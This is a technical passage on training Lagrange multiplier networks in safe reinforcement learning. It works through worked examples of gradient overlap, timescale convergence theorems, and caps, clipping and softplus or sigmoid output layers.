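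The explanation needs correcting, however, because the two-state example has no nonlinearity and its step is still distorted. The distortion comes from the overlap between gradients at different states. Nonlinearity adds to it by making the kernel change during training, and the function that keeps the network's output positive also rescales each step.

The network's step is still an ascent step on the average objective. In the two-state example, the average of λ(s)g(s) rises by ½·2·0.6α − ½·1·0.3α = 0.45α, which is α times the squared length of the vector (0.6, −0.3). The same holds for any network when the step is small. The update improves the average by moving λ(A) further in the right direction than it moves λ(B) in the wrong one.

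Overlap can also change where training stops. The weights stop moving when the average of g(s)∇λ(s) is zero. With two states and two independent features, this requires a zero violation at both states, as long as neither multiplier is at its floor. A real network has far fewer weights than there are states in the buffer, so violations at some states can balance slack at others without moving the weights. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, has on the order of 100,000 weights for up to two million stored states. In the extreme case of one shared weight, training stops when the average violation is zero, even if some states still violate the constraint, which is the weakness of a single multiplier.

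Zhang and colleagues propose to train the network by regression instead. For each sampled state, they compute a dual target, max{λ(s) + ρg(s), 0}, where ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty, and reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. They treat the target as a constant when computing the gradient. If the target is above zero at every sampled state, the target minus the output is ρg(s), so the first regression step with learning rate β changes the weights by 2βρ E_s[g(s)∇λ(s)], which is the gradient ascent rule with α = 2βρ. Any advantage of the regression must therefore come from later steps or from states where the target is zero.

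The two-state example shows the effect of the later steps. Both multipliers start at 5 and ρ = 1, so the targets are 7 for A and 4 for B.

| Regression steps | λ(A), β = 0.5 | λ(B), β = 0.5 | λ(A), β = 0.05 | λ(B), β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| 5 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 5.26 | 5.11 |
| Very many | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

With the larger learning rate, λ(B) rises at first and falls below its starting value only at the fourth step. Zhang and colleagues take five steps per update. With the smaller learning rate, five steps are too few to make λ(B) start falling, and the result is close to five steps of gradient ascent.

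In the table, the target stays fixed during the five steps, as in the theory behind the method. The practical loss, however, computes the target from the network's current output. If the program recomputes the target at every step, all five steps follow the gradient ascent rule wherever the target is positive. The regression therefore performs dual ascent on the function only if the target stays fixed and the network fits it closely.

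To correct this distortion in critics, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the errors in a batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix before computing the step. In the two-state example, this moves the weights by α(2, −4.33), which changes λ(A) by exactly 2α and λ(B) by −α. Their algorithm trained stably on simulated robots without the slowly changing copies of critics that such methods usually need. But it ran more than 50% slower than their implementation of a standard algorithm, and it sometimes diverged when the network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The correction covers only the states in the batch, so updates can still have side effects on other states.

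### When spreading helps

A multiplier network needs some spreading in a continuous state space, because the policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A table leaves the multiplier of an unvisited state at its starting value, however dangerous the state is. If the example had a third state C that was also dangerous but never sampled, with features (0.96, −0.28), its kernel value would be 0.96 with A and 0.6 with B. Each update would then raise C's multiplier by α(0.96 − 0.3) = 0.66α, so C would already have a penalty when the policy first reached it.

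Spreading updates between states helps when states with similar gradients also need similar multipliers, as Bohez and colleagues assumed. In the braking example of Yang and colleagues, a car can slow down by up to 10 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, a car 15 metres from the obstacle and one 14 metres away are both certain to crash, so a penalty learned from one suits the other. But full braking from that speed takes 20²/(2·10) = 20 metres, so the car can stop in time from 21 metres away but not from 19. These two states are almost identical inputs to a network, yet dual ascent with a separate multiplier for each state would drive one multiplier to a finite value and the other to infinity. The network's errors should therefore be worst at the edge of the feasible region, where an accurate multiplier matters most.

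A good multiplier network helps most in rarely visited states. Based on maps of their network's output, Zhang and colleagues report sensible multipliers at speeds their agent seldom reached in training.

Network design influences how far updates spread. Achiam and colleagues measured the kernels of newly initialised critics on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. An update's effect on other pairs, relative to its effect on the sampled pair, grew with the number of layers and showed no clear relation to the number of units per layer. ReLU networks, the type Zhang and colleagues use, commonly spread updates the most. Networks with sine units spread them less, and their updates moved the estimates closer to the intended direction. Yet in a standard algorithm the sine networks generally earned less reward than the ReLU ones, although Achiam and colleagues had not retuned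 the other settings for them.

Tang and Berseth kept the architecture and changed the training objective. At each update they draw a separate batch and penalise any change in the network's outputs on it, which reduced churn in critics and policies and improved learning on several sets of tasks. The same penalty on a multiplier network would keep updates at a hazard from changing the multipliers of nearby safe states and the network from forgetting old penalties, but it would also limit the useful spread to states like C.

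## Convergence theorems: learning rates, delayed updates and the critic

The calculations so far assumed that multiplier updates use the current policy's exact constraint violation. In training, they use the cost critic's estimate, and the policy changes again before the critic has caught up. Convergence theorems address this by requiring the networks to learn at very different speeds. The two most common stabilisers, lowering the multiplier's learning rate and updating it less often, roughly meet this requirement.

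### What a lagging critic does

Take the robot with a speed limit of 1 again, where u is the violation and m is the error in the multiplier. Add a critic whose estimate c moves towards the true violation at rate η_c, and let the multiplier follow c instead of u:

c′ = η_c(u − c), u′ = −η_x(u + m), m′ = η_λ c.

The characteristic equation is now cubic:

s³ + (η_x + η_c)s² + η_x η_c s + η_x η_c η_λ = 0.

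By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, which tests whether all roots have negative real parts, the oscillations die out only if η_λ < η_x + η_c. When the violation was exact and the steps were small, they died out no matter how fast the multiplier moved.

If the policy and the critic both learn at 0.01, oscillation begins at a multiplier rate of about 0.0015, compared with 0.0025 before. At a multiplier rate of 0.01, the swings take about 570 updates to halve instead of 140. At 0.04, they grow. If the reward has no curvature, the swings grow at every combination of rates, because the term in s disappears and the criterion always fails.

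Real critics can lag much further behind, because they learn from their own estimates. Suppose a policy takes dangerous actions in 12% of steps, each with a cost of 1, so its cost value is 12 at every state with a discount factor of 0.99. If the policy improves to 9%, the true value falls to 9, and the critic's estimates are too high by 3 everywhere. The training target for each state is the cost just incurred plus 0.99 times the next estimate, so the target is still too high by 2.97, and fitting it perfectly removes only 1% of the error.

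Ma and colleagues compute these targets from a slow copy of the critic, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, so the error in the example shrinks by only 0.005% per update. With their threshold of 10, the estimated violation stays positive for about 22,000 updates after the policy has become safe, and the multiplier rises during all of them. This is the worst case, since an error confined to a few states disappears faster.

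A critic's error can also be permanent. Dual ascent settles where the estimated violation is zero, so a critic that is 0.05 too low leaves the true cost value 0.05 above the threshold. Overestimates can be worse. If the threshold is 0.1 and the critic outputs 0.15 at a perfectly safe state, no policy can remove the estimated violation, and the multiplier grows as if the state were infeasible. An error of 0.15 is tiny on a scale from 0 to 100, but lowering the multiplier's learning rate only delays the growth it causes.

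### Learning at several speeds

The theorems rest on stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy updates of the form

z ← z + β_k(F(z) + noise),

where β_k is the step size at update k and the noise averages to zero given everything that came before. The step sizes must satisfy

Σβ_k = ∞ and Σβ_k² < ∞.

The infinite sum lets z move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares keeps the total variance from the noise finite. If z also stays bounded and F is smooth enough, the path of z approaches a solution of the differential equation z′ = F(z).

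The critic, policy and multiplier have step sizes β₁, β₂ and β₃ respectively. Each step size must satisfy both conditions, and the ratios β₂/β₁ and β₃/β₂ must also tend to zero, so the critic is the fastest and the multiplier the slowest.

The ratios keep the multiplier nearly still while the policy adapts. Over a stretch of updates in which the policy's step sizes add up to 1, the multiplier's add up to about β₃/β₂, which tends to zero. Over a stretch in which the multiplier's step sizes add up to 1, the policy's add up to about β₂/β₃, which tends to infinity, so the policy has time to converge for the current multiplier. The same argument applies to the policy and the critic.

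*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) describes the multiplier in this situation as "quasi-static". Its proof treats the multiplier as a constant, which turns the policy's problem into ordinary unconstrained reinforcement learning.

The speed-limit problem shows why the oscillation disappears. For a fixed λ, the best speed is 2 − λ, so once the policy has converged, the violation is 1 − λ, or −m. Then m follows m′ = −η_λ m and decays smoothly. Reversing the order would be harmful, because a multiplier that learned much faster than the policy would climb to its cap under any violation and drop to zero under any slack before the policy had moved.

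The step sizes k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier meet all the conditions. After a million updates, the multiplier's step is about a sixteenth of the policy's. In the speed-limit problem, oscillation stops when this ratio falls below a quarter, which happens after 1,024 updates. A vanishing ratio eventually falls below any positive threshold, so nobody has to know the threshold in advance. But with a cost ten times larger, the threshold is 100 times lower, and the ratio takes about ten trillion updates to reach it.

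The argument also requires each multiplier value to lead to a single final policy that changes continuously with the multiplier, which the distributed method states as an assumption. The robot that simply earns more the faster it goes violates this assumption. If its speed can range from 0 to 2, the best speed is 2 for any λ below 1 and 0 for any λ above 1. With η_x = 0.01 and η_λ = 0.0001, the multiplier stays within about 0.1 of its correct value, but the speed still swings between 0 and 2 in cycles of roughly 6,300 updates. Slowing the multiplier further lengthens the cycles but doesn't stop the swings.

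Researchers have extended the method to more networks. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives conditions that guarantee bounded updates and convergence for any number of timescales. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits a quantile of the cost instead of its average. It has three timescales but merges the two faster ones into a single variable, so the standard two-timescale result applies.

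### A theorem for one multiplier

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applies this theory to a single multiplier, which enforces a limit on average motor torque in the paper's robot tasks. The basic version of the method has no critic and estimates rewards and costs from complete runs, so it needs only two timescales. By Theorem 1, the policy and the multiplier converge almost surely (with probability one) to a fixed point. Besides the step-size conditions, the theorem requires bounded noise and a projection after each update that keeps the policy's weights in a bounded convex set and the multiplier between 0 and λ_max.

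A fixed point need not satisfy the constraint. To guarantee that it does, Tessler and colleagues assume that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. A growing multiplier then makes the cost dominate the objective until the policy reaches such a minimum. Without this assumption, training may settle on a policy that breaks the constraint, and they say the constraint is then only a regularizer, a penalty with maximum strength λ_max.

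The full algorithm adds a critic on the fastest timescale, which estimates the reward minus λ times the cost. Theorem 2 covers this version if every local minimum of the discounted cost also satisfies the original limit. The paper's example is a robot that can always reach a policy of zero torque, which minimises both costs. In tests with a torque limit of 25%, the final torque exceeded the limit for three of the six robots, by at most 1.7 percentage points.

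Their multiplier update uses the cost measured in complete runs instead of the critic's estimate, so critic errors can distort the policy update but not the measured constraint violation. A multiplier network can't easily use measured costs this way, because there is usually only one noisy sample for each state.

### A theorem for a multiplier network

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence for an algorithm with a multiplier network. It constrains the worst violation that will ever occur from a state, instead of a discounted sum of costs. In one of its tasks, for example, a simulated drone must never leave a band of altitudes. A critic estimates this worst violation, and the multiplier network climbs on the estimate. Theorem 5.5 says that the policy converges almost surely to a locally optimal one under four assumptions:

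- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards and constraint values are bounded.
- Some policy satisfies the constraint from every starting state where that is possible.
- The critics, the policy and the multiplier network are continuously differentiable in their weights, and their gradients are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate.
- The three step sizes satisfy the conditions above, with the critics fastest and the multiplier network slowest.

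The algorithm also projects the policy and multiplier network weights onto bounded sets and caps the multiplier, which would otherwise diverge at infeasible states.

The proof treats the networks one at a time. With the policy fixed, each full critic update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, so the critics converge to the exact values. The policy's update is then the true gradient of the objective plus noise that averages to zero and a critic error that vanishes. The objective never rises along the corresponding differential equation, so a policy that starts close enough to a local minimum converges to it. The same argument, with the objective rising instead, shows that the multiplier's weights converge to a local maximum. These two points form a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy lowers the objective and no small change to the multiplier's weights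 raises it.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same structure with four timescales. It adds a function that estimates reachability, which learns at a rate between those of the policy and the multiplier. The algorithm also converges to a local saddle point.

Such results are local and concern only the limit. They do not establish which saddle point training will reach, how good it is, or how long training will take. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the slowly changing multiplier network as capturing overall trends in feasibility.

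The last step of the proof, from a saddle point to a policy that satisfies the constraint at every state, seems to need a further assumption that the network is flexible enough to raise the multiplier wherever there is a violation. The four assumptions allow a network with one weight w that outputs the same multiplier everywhere. Suppose two states are equally common, the speed limit is 1 in both, and the reward is highest at a speed of 3 in the first state and 1 in the second, with the same curvature as before. Training settles at w = 1, with speeds of 2 and 0. The violations of +1 and −1 cancel, but the first state still breaks the constraint.

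### Two ways to slow the multiplier

Practical algorithms replace the vanishing ratio of step sizes with a roughly fixed one by giving the multiplier a smaller learning rate, updating it only once every m steps, or both. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) proved that delayed updating with a single multiplier converges in the limit of small steps, and an interval of 10 was enough in its numerical examples.

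Zhang and colleagues delay updates to their multiplier network because the update rule relies on the assumption that the policy has nearly converged. Ma and colleagues took the idea of a delay from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and from algorithms that delay policy updates. They also waited to train the multiplier network until the cost value came close to the threshold. They report that these changes made training much more stable, but they did not test them separately.

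With plain gradient ascent, the two methods move the multiplier equally fast on average. Over m steps at learning rate α/m, the weights change by

(α/m) Σ g∇λ ≈ α g∇λ,

provided that the violation changes little in the meantime. One delayed update at rate α makes the same change. The small steps average the noise of m batches, though, so their total has only 1/m of the variance of a single delayed update with the same batch size. The delayed update is cheaper to compute and uses the violation after the policy and the critic have had m steps to respond.

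Adam changes the comparison because it divides the average gradient by the gradient's recent size. The table shows three ways to slow a multiplier by a factor of 12, the update interval that Ma and colleagues used in their obstacle tasks.

| Change | Plain gradient ascent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the learning rate by 12 | 12 times slower | 12 times slower |
| Update once every 12 steps | 12 times slower | 12 times slower, with a memory that spans 12 times as many policy steps |
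| Divide the multiplier's objective by 12 | 12 times slower | Almost no change |

The longer memory matters when a violation ends. In the earlier example of a violation that turned into slack, Adam kept raising the multiplier for another 28 updates and took smaller downward steps than plain ascent for roughly 1,400 updates. With one update every 12 training steps, these periods last about 340 and 17,000 steps. A smaller learning rate therefore suits Adam better when the policy changes quickly, unless the designer shortens Adam's averaging windows.

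Because Adam's learning rate applies to each weight and not to the output, a multiplier network's output can change faster than the policy can respond, even if it has the smallest learning rate of all the networks.

### The price of a slow multiplier

In the speed-limit problem, every update adds η_λ times the violation to λ, which must rise from 0 to 1. The net violation over the whole run (violations minus any slack) must therefore be 1/η_λ, which is 25 at a rate of 0.04 and 1,000 at a rate of 0.001. For a multiplier stored as a number, this holds however the policy learns, as long as the multiplier ends at its correct value without touching its floor. Dividing the rate by ten makes the swings smaller but multiplies the net violation during training by ten.

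When the multiplier is updated only once every m training steps, the violations between updates do not count towards it, so the total violation over all steps is roughly m times as large. Leaving the multiplier untrained at first, as Ma and colleagues do, can add to the violations if the cost value passes the threshold before the multiplier has grown.

Constraint violations during training may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real robot each one can do damage. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its method aims for safety after convergence, not during learning. It reports more violations early in training and attributes them to exploring the boundary of the feasible region instead of staying well inside it.

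Lowering a multiplier that is no longer needed can take even longer. Suppose the policy finds a safe route, so the multiplier should fall from 2 to 0. With a threshold of 0.1, the slack is at most 0.1, so plain dual ascent at a rate of 0.001 needs at least 20,000 updates. At one update every 12 steps, the policy gives up reward for unnecessary caution over at least 240,000 steps. Adam would need about 2,000 updates after its initial lag, since its step size doesn't depend on the size of the slack. A decaying learning rate slows the decrease further. Under the 1/k schedule, the rates sum to about 7.5 over the first 1,000 updates and only 6.9 over the next 999,000, so a multiplier that is wrong late in training takes a long time to correct.

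### Assumptions that deep learning breaks

In practice, the ratios of the step sizes do not shrink to zero. In the drone experiments of *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the multiplier's learning rate goes from 3% of the policy's at the start to 10% at the end, and the policy's goes from 20% of the critic's to 100%. The paper acknowledges that a finite run cannot meet the step-size conditions and says that it only keeps the rates in the right order. Tessler and colleagues reversed part of that order by training the critic at half the policy's learning rate. Their multiplier's learning rate decayed by at most about 0.1% over a robot run.

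Gradient clipping is a weak substitute for projection. The reachability paper uses it to keep the networks' weights in a bounded set, but clipping limits only the length of each step, so many clipped steps in the same direction can still take the weights arbitrarily far from where they started.

The proof that the critic converges assumes that its estimates are stored in a table. This guarantee does not extend to a network trained on old experience and on its own estimates for the next state. Such a network can diverge, a problem Achiam and colleagues studied. The later stages of the proof need the critic's error to vanish, so they do not hold if the critic fails to converge. The proof also assumes a fixed distribution of sampled states, but the contents of a replay buffer change with the policy.

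Some of the assumptions are easier to satisfy. Continuous states break the finiteness assumption, but the reachability paper notes that a designer could divide the state space into cells, losing some accuracy. Networks with ReLU units are not continuously differentiable, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. Smooth units such as ELU, which the paper uses, meet the condition as long as the weights stay bounded.

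The convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues has no step-size conditions, but it assumes that the policy fully minimises its objective before each multiplier update. Five hundred or even several thousand gradient steps on a network may not achieve this, so the theorem's guarantee may not hold in practice.

The reachability proof requires a finite cap, λ_max, on the multiplier to bound the noise in the policy's updates. But the paper's objective averages over all starting states, including infeasible ones, and is equivalent to the original problem only as λ_max tends to infinity. With any finite cap, the algorithm therefore solves a slightly different problem, and the size of the difference depends on the cap.

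## Calculations for bounded multipliers: clipping and output activations

The size of a cap λ_max relative to the correct multiplier determines whether the cap changes the solution that training reaches. How quickly a multiplier can leave the cap depends on where in the program the designer applies the cap.

### Caps and exact penalties

Write f(x) for the loss and g(x) for the violation, as in the speed-limit problem, where f(x) = ½(x − 2)² and g(x) = x − 1. The multiplier moves so as to raise λg(x). If λ has to stay between 0 and λ_max, the highest value this term can reach is λ_max times the violation, or zero where there is slack. Training with a cap therefore minimises

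f(x) + λ_max max{0, g(x)}.

If f and g are convex and λ_max exceeds the correct multiplier λ*, minimising f(x) + λ_max max(0, g(x)) gives the same solution as the constrained problem. The constrained solution x* minimises f(x) + λ*g(x), and λ*g(x*) = 0 by complementary slackness, so f(x) + λ*g(x) is at least f(x*) at every x. At a point that breaks the constraint, g(x) is positive, so replacing λ* with the larger λ_max makes the total strictly greater than f(x*). At a point that satisfies the constraint, the penalty is zero, and f(x) is at least f(x*) because x* solves the constrained problem.

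*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this result for one constraint, provided that some point strictly satisfies it. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers several constraints with one shared weight, which must be at least the largest correct multiplier. This condition is slightly weaker because it allows equality. Equality is enough in the speed-limit problem, but not if the robot's reward equals its speed. With f(x) = −x and a weight of 1, the total is −1 at the limit and at every speed above it, so a policy that exceeds the limit is as good as one that stays at it.

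If the cap is below λ*, training settles at a point that violates the constraint. With a cap of 0.5 in the speed-limit problem, the slope x − 2 + 0.5 is zero at x = 1.5, so the robot settles at 50% over the limit. The multiplier stays at its cap because the violation never ends. The next table shows approximate results for the run with the fastest multiplier (η_x = 0.01 and η_λ = 0.04, starting from x = 2 and λ = 0), repeated under different caps.

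| Cap on λ | Updates until the violation is below 0.1 | Lowest x | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 110 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 240 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | never | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A cap just above λ* removes most of the overshoot, because the multiplier has less excess to lose once the speed reaches the limit. However, the initial return to safety is slower.

In an infeasible state, the cap can also keep the policy's updates stable. In the earlier example, where no speed satisfies the constraint, steps became unstable once λ reached about 200. A cap of 5 prevents this but leaves the speed at 1/3 instead of 0, which raises the violation from its minimum of 2 to about 2.06.

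### The height of the cap

To set the cap above λ*, the designer has to know roughly how large λ* is. That depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every correct multiplier by ten. Ma and colleagues scaled the rewards in their speed-limit tasks by 0.2, which makes the correct multipliers one fifth as large as with the raw rewards.

Their estimate of the multiplier's scale, the average size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient, could serve as a first guess for a cap. But this ratio changes with the policy. In the speed-limit problem, it is 1 at the solution and 0 at a speed of 2, where an unconstrained policy would settle. A cap must also allow for the largest multiplier, and an average over states is a poor guide to that. Boero and colleagues showed that rarely sampled states can need the largest multipliers.

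Choosing a cap is also harder because neural network losses are not convex. Suppose the robot's reward is ½x² and its top speed is 4. The correct multiplier at the limit is still 1, but with a cap of 1.5, a robot that starts at a speed of 2 accelerates to 4, where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The cap has to exceed 2.5 for the limit to be the best speed overall, and 4 for the robot to slow down from every speed above the limit.

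*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a fixed weight of 5 on all its tasks and acknowledges that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate. An error in the weight matters less than usual because a second stage of the method corrects the policy's actions.

### A fixed penalty in place of the network

If a high enough weight gives the right solution, a designer could drop the multiplier network and keep only the weight. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software package for safe driving, because the multiplier network in Feasible Actor-Critic oscillated and was unstable. They penalize the policy by κ times the estimated violation only where that estimate is positive.

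One weight can replace many multipliers because the penalty switches on and off. With κ = 5 and a policy learning rate of 0.01, a robot just above the speed limit slows by 0.04 at the next update, and one just below it speeds up by 0.01. The penalty is therefore active in about one update out of five and averages 1, which is the correct multiplier. With κ = 50, a single update cuts the speed to about half the limit, and the robot needs 40 updates to recover. Oversized weights therefore cause large jumps in speed, though an optimizer such as Adam limits their size.

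In *SafeRL-Kit*'s experiments, the cost sometimes failed to converge when κ was too small, while all sufficiently large values gave nearly identical curves, as the theorem predicts. The paper recommends values above 5. Over five runs on a task with a speed limit, agents trained with the fixed penalty averaged a reward of 685 and a cost of 5.4 per episode, against 632 and 7.8 for Feasible Actor-Critic. In simulated traffic, they reached their destination slightly more often than Feasible Actor-Critic agents (73% against 68%) but had a higher cost (4.3 against 3.3). The fixed penalty is competitive but not clearly safer. It also produces no map of multipliers, so it can't be used to identify infeasible states.

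### Where to clip

Designers who keep the multiplier network can clip its output in several places, which behave very differently once a multiplier has reached the cap.

Suppose the cap is 5 and a stored multiplier has a learning rate of 0.01. The policy violates the constraint by 2 for 10,000 updates, then finds a way around the hazard and has a slack of 0.1 from then on.

**Clipping only in the policy loss.** The policy's loss uses min{λ, λ_max}, but the multiplier is trained without the cap. When λ_max is 5, λ can still climb to 200. Once the violation ends, λ falls by 0.001 per update, so the policy's loss keeps the full penalty for another 195,000 updates. Control engineers call this integrator windup.

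Shared weights also spread the multiplier's growth to other states. In the example of an infeasible state A beside a safe state B, both multipliers are above 5 after about 1,700 updates, and the cap then gives both states the same maximum penalty.

**Clipping inside the multiplier's loss.** The network maximises min{λ(s), λ_max}g(s). Above the cap, the gradient is zero whether the constraint is violated or slack, so the multiplier stops growing, but slack at that state can't lower it either. For example, with a cap of 5, a violation of 3 raises the multiplier by 0.03 in one update, from 4.98 to 5.01. After that, only updates for other states can move it, through the network's shared parameters. A designer can avoid this by removing the gradient only when the output is above the cap and the violation is positive.

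Capping λ(A) also helps correct λ(B). In the two-state example, λ(A) reaches the cap after about 830 updates, when λ(B) is 2.5. After that, A pushes upwards in only about 40% of updates, just enough to offset B's downward pull on λ(A). This is too little to hold up λ(B), which falls to zero over the next 1,400 updates. The multipliers end at 5 for A and 0 for B, which is the right pattern.

The simplest remedy for a stored multiplier is to clip it after every update, as Tessler and colleagues did with their single multiplier. The multiplier then falls below the cap at the first update with slack and reaches 4 after 1,000 such updates.

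A multiplier network stores weights instead of multipliers, and clipping the weights bounds the multipliers only roughly because the effective cap varies from state to state. If the last layer adds up 256 units that each output at most 1, limiting every weight to 5/256, or about 0.02, keeps the multiplier from exceeding 5. But in a state that activates only 26 of the units, the multiplier then cannot exceed about 0.5.

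Clipping the target works better if the network trains by regression. The target becomes

min{max{λ(s) + ρg(s), 0}, λ_max}.

If the output has drifted up to 6, the target is 5 whether the constraint is violated or has a small slack, so the squared error pulls the output back. At an infeasible state, the target stops rising at the upper limit, and the updates shrink as the output approaches it. Zhang and colleagues keep the target at or above zero but set no upper limit on it. They cap only the penalty strength ρ, so their target at an infeasible state keeps rising with the output.

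### Softplus outputs and the floor at zero

The same choices apply to the floor at zero. Ma and colleagues list a linear output layer for their networks, which can produce negative numbers. If a program replaced negative outputs with zero only in the policy update, the output itself would keep falling as long as the constraint had slack. After 10,000 updates at a slack of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, it would be around −100, and a violation of 1 would then have to last 10,000 updates before any penalty appeared.

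*SafeRL-Kit*'s version of Feasible Actor-Critic uses a softplus output instead, as does Seo (2025), in *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The network computes an unrestricted number z, and the multiplier is

λ = log(1 + e^z),

which is always positive and close to z when z is large. Its slope with respect to z is 1 − e^(−λ). The slope enters the update twice, once in the gradient for z and again when the change in z becomes a change in λ. If z is a stored number, one small step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the multiplier by

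Δλ ≈ αg(1 − e^(−λ))².

The table shows how long the multiplier takes to reach 1 under a constant violation of 1, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Starting λ | Step relative to a plain multiplier | Updates to reach 1 with softplus | Updates to reach 1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (z = 0) | 25% | 96 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1,170 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 10,400 | 99 |

The delay comes from past slack. Under these updates, the quantity z − e^(−z) changes by αg with each update, as an unbounded multiplier would. When λ is small, this quantity is close to −1/λ. A slack of 1 that lasts 10,000 updates lowers it by 100 and leaves λ near 0.01, and an equal violation takes another 10,000 updates to reverse this. Softplus therefore has nearly the same delay as a floor applied only to the multiplier value used by the policy.

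Adam removes much of the delay for a stored multiplier because it divides the gradient by its recent size. Moving λ from 0.01 to 1 requires z to rise by about 5.1, which takes at most about 510 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 once Adam's averages have adjusted to the small gradients. In a network, Adam rescales the average gradient of a whole batch, so states with tiny multipliers still contribute little to the update compared with states with large ones.

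The weak influence of states with small multipliers has good and bad effects. In the two-state example, if the infeasible state A makes up 20% of the samples, plain shared weights let both multipliers fall. If softplus is applied to the weighted sum z, the slack at B loses influence as λ(B) shrinks, so λ(A) eventually rises as it should. But updates from A also keep pushing λ(B) up, and it settles where the softplus slope is 0.4, at a multiplier of about 0.51, so the safe state B permanently keeps a small penalty.

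Softplus has no upper limit. Seo trained a multiplier network with PPO and varied the initial bias of the last layer, which is added to z. With a bias of 0, the policy behaved almost as if it had no constraint for the first 300 epochs. A bias of 20 worked best, and biases of 40 and 60 made the policy too cautious. Most of the delay at 0 came from how far the multipliers had to grow, which was far beyond 2 in these runs. The softplus slope explains only a small part of it, because the slope is already 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.86 at a multiplier of 2. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the multiplier climbed from about 200 to about 500 over 600 epochs while the reward declined.

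### Sigmoid outputs

A sigmoid builds the cap into the network:

λ = λ_max/(1 + e^(−z)).

The output needs no extra clipping because it always lies between 0 and λ_max. Its slope is λ(1 − λ/λ_max), which peaks at λ_max/4 when λ is half of λ_max and falls to about 1/25 of that peak when λ is 99% of λ_max. The change in λ scales with the square of the slope, so a violation that changes λ by 1 at half of λ_max changes it by about 0.0016 at 99% of λ_max.

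A tight cap is therefore a poor choice with a sigmoid. If the correct multiplier is 99% of the cap, the learned multiplier slows down as it approaches the correct value. With a cap of 5 and the same learning rate and violation as before, going from 2.5 to 4.5 takes about 270 updates, and reaching 4.95 takes another 1,900. A cap at twice the correct multiplier would put the correct value at the sigmoid's steepest point.

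A very high cap makes the multiplier's steps too large. At the midpoint, the step is λ_max²/16 times the step of a plain multiplier, which is about 1.6 times for a cap of 5 and 625 times for a cap of 100. With a cap of 100, a single update at a violation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves the multiplier from 50 to about 56. A higher cap therefore needs a lower learning rate.

The sigmoid also winds up. In the earlier example, where a state has a violation of 2 for 10,000 updates and then a slack of 0.1, a multiplier that starts at the midpoint of 2.5 reaches 4.995, just below the cap, by the end of the violation. Returning to 2.5 then takes 200,000 updates under plain gradient ascent. The slope near the cap is so small that slack hardly moves the multiplier. As with softplus, Adam shortens the delay for a single stored number but doesn't reduce the imbalance between states in a batch.

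### Loss of the feasibility signal

Ma and colleagues take very large multipliers as a sign of infeasibility, and a cap removes them. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) likewise treat a multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite when they train a policy for highway driving. If the cap is below such a threshold, no state counts as infeasible.

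A higher cap does not fully restore the signal that distinguishes infeasible states from feasible ones. With a cap of 5, the multiplier ends at 5 and the violation persists both in an infeasible state and in a feasible state whose correct multiplier is 8. Raising the cap to 10 would separate these two states, but nobody knows in advance which states would benefit.

Clipping the multiplier only where the policy reads it preserves the signal of continued violation, because the network's raw output keeps growing. The drawbacks are that the multiplier recovers late and that large values spread to safe neighbouring states. A sigmoid preserves a weaker signal in its input, z. In the example above, z is about 6.9 after 10,000 updates of violation, compared with 2.2 for a state that has settled at 90% of the cap. Another 10,000 updates would add only 0.7.

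### Dividing the policy's loss by 1 + λ

The policy can also be protected from large multipliers without any limit on λ. The normalisation that Stooke and colleagues used with a single multiplier changes the policy's loss to

(−v + λg)/(1 + λ).

The weights on reward and cost then add up to one. Since every term has the same divisor, the rescaling changes only the size of the policy's steps, not the best policy for a given λ. The code library FSRL offers this rescaling as an option for its Lagrangian agents.

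If the policy trains with Adam, a constant change in gradient scale cancels out, so dividing by 1 + λ matters mainly when λ changes quickly. If the policy's gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger, Adam's steps, with the usual decay rates, grow to about 6.5 times their normal size within a dozen updates and then shrink again. Dividing by 1 + λ removes most of this surge.

When each state has its own multiplier, the designer must choose between one divisor for the whole batch and a separate one for each state. Separate divisors change the problem. Suppose a policy must use the same speed in two equally common states. Both have the reward from the speed-limit problem, but the limit of 1 applies only in the first. Without normalisation, a multiplier of 2 brings the speed down to 1. With separate divisors, the speed is 1.5 at a multiplier of 2, 1.17 at 10 and 1.02 at 100.

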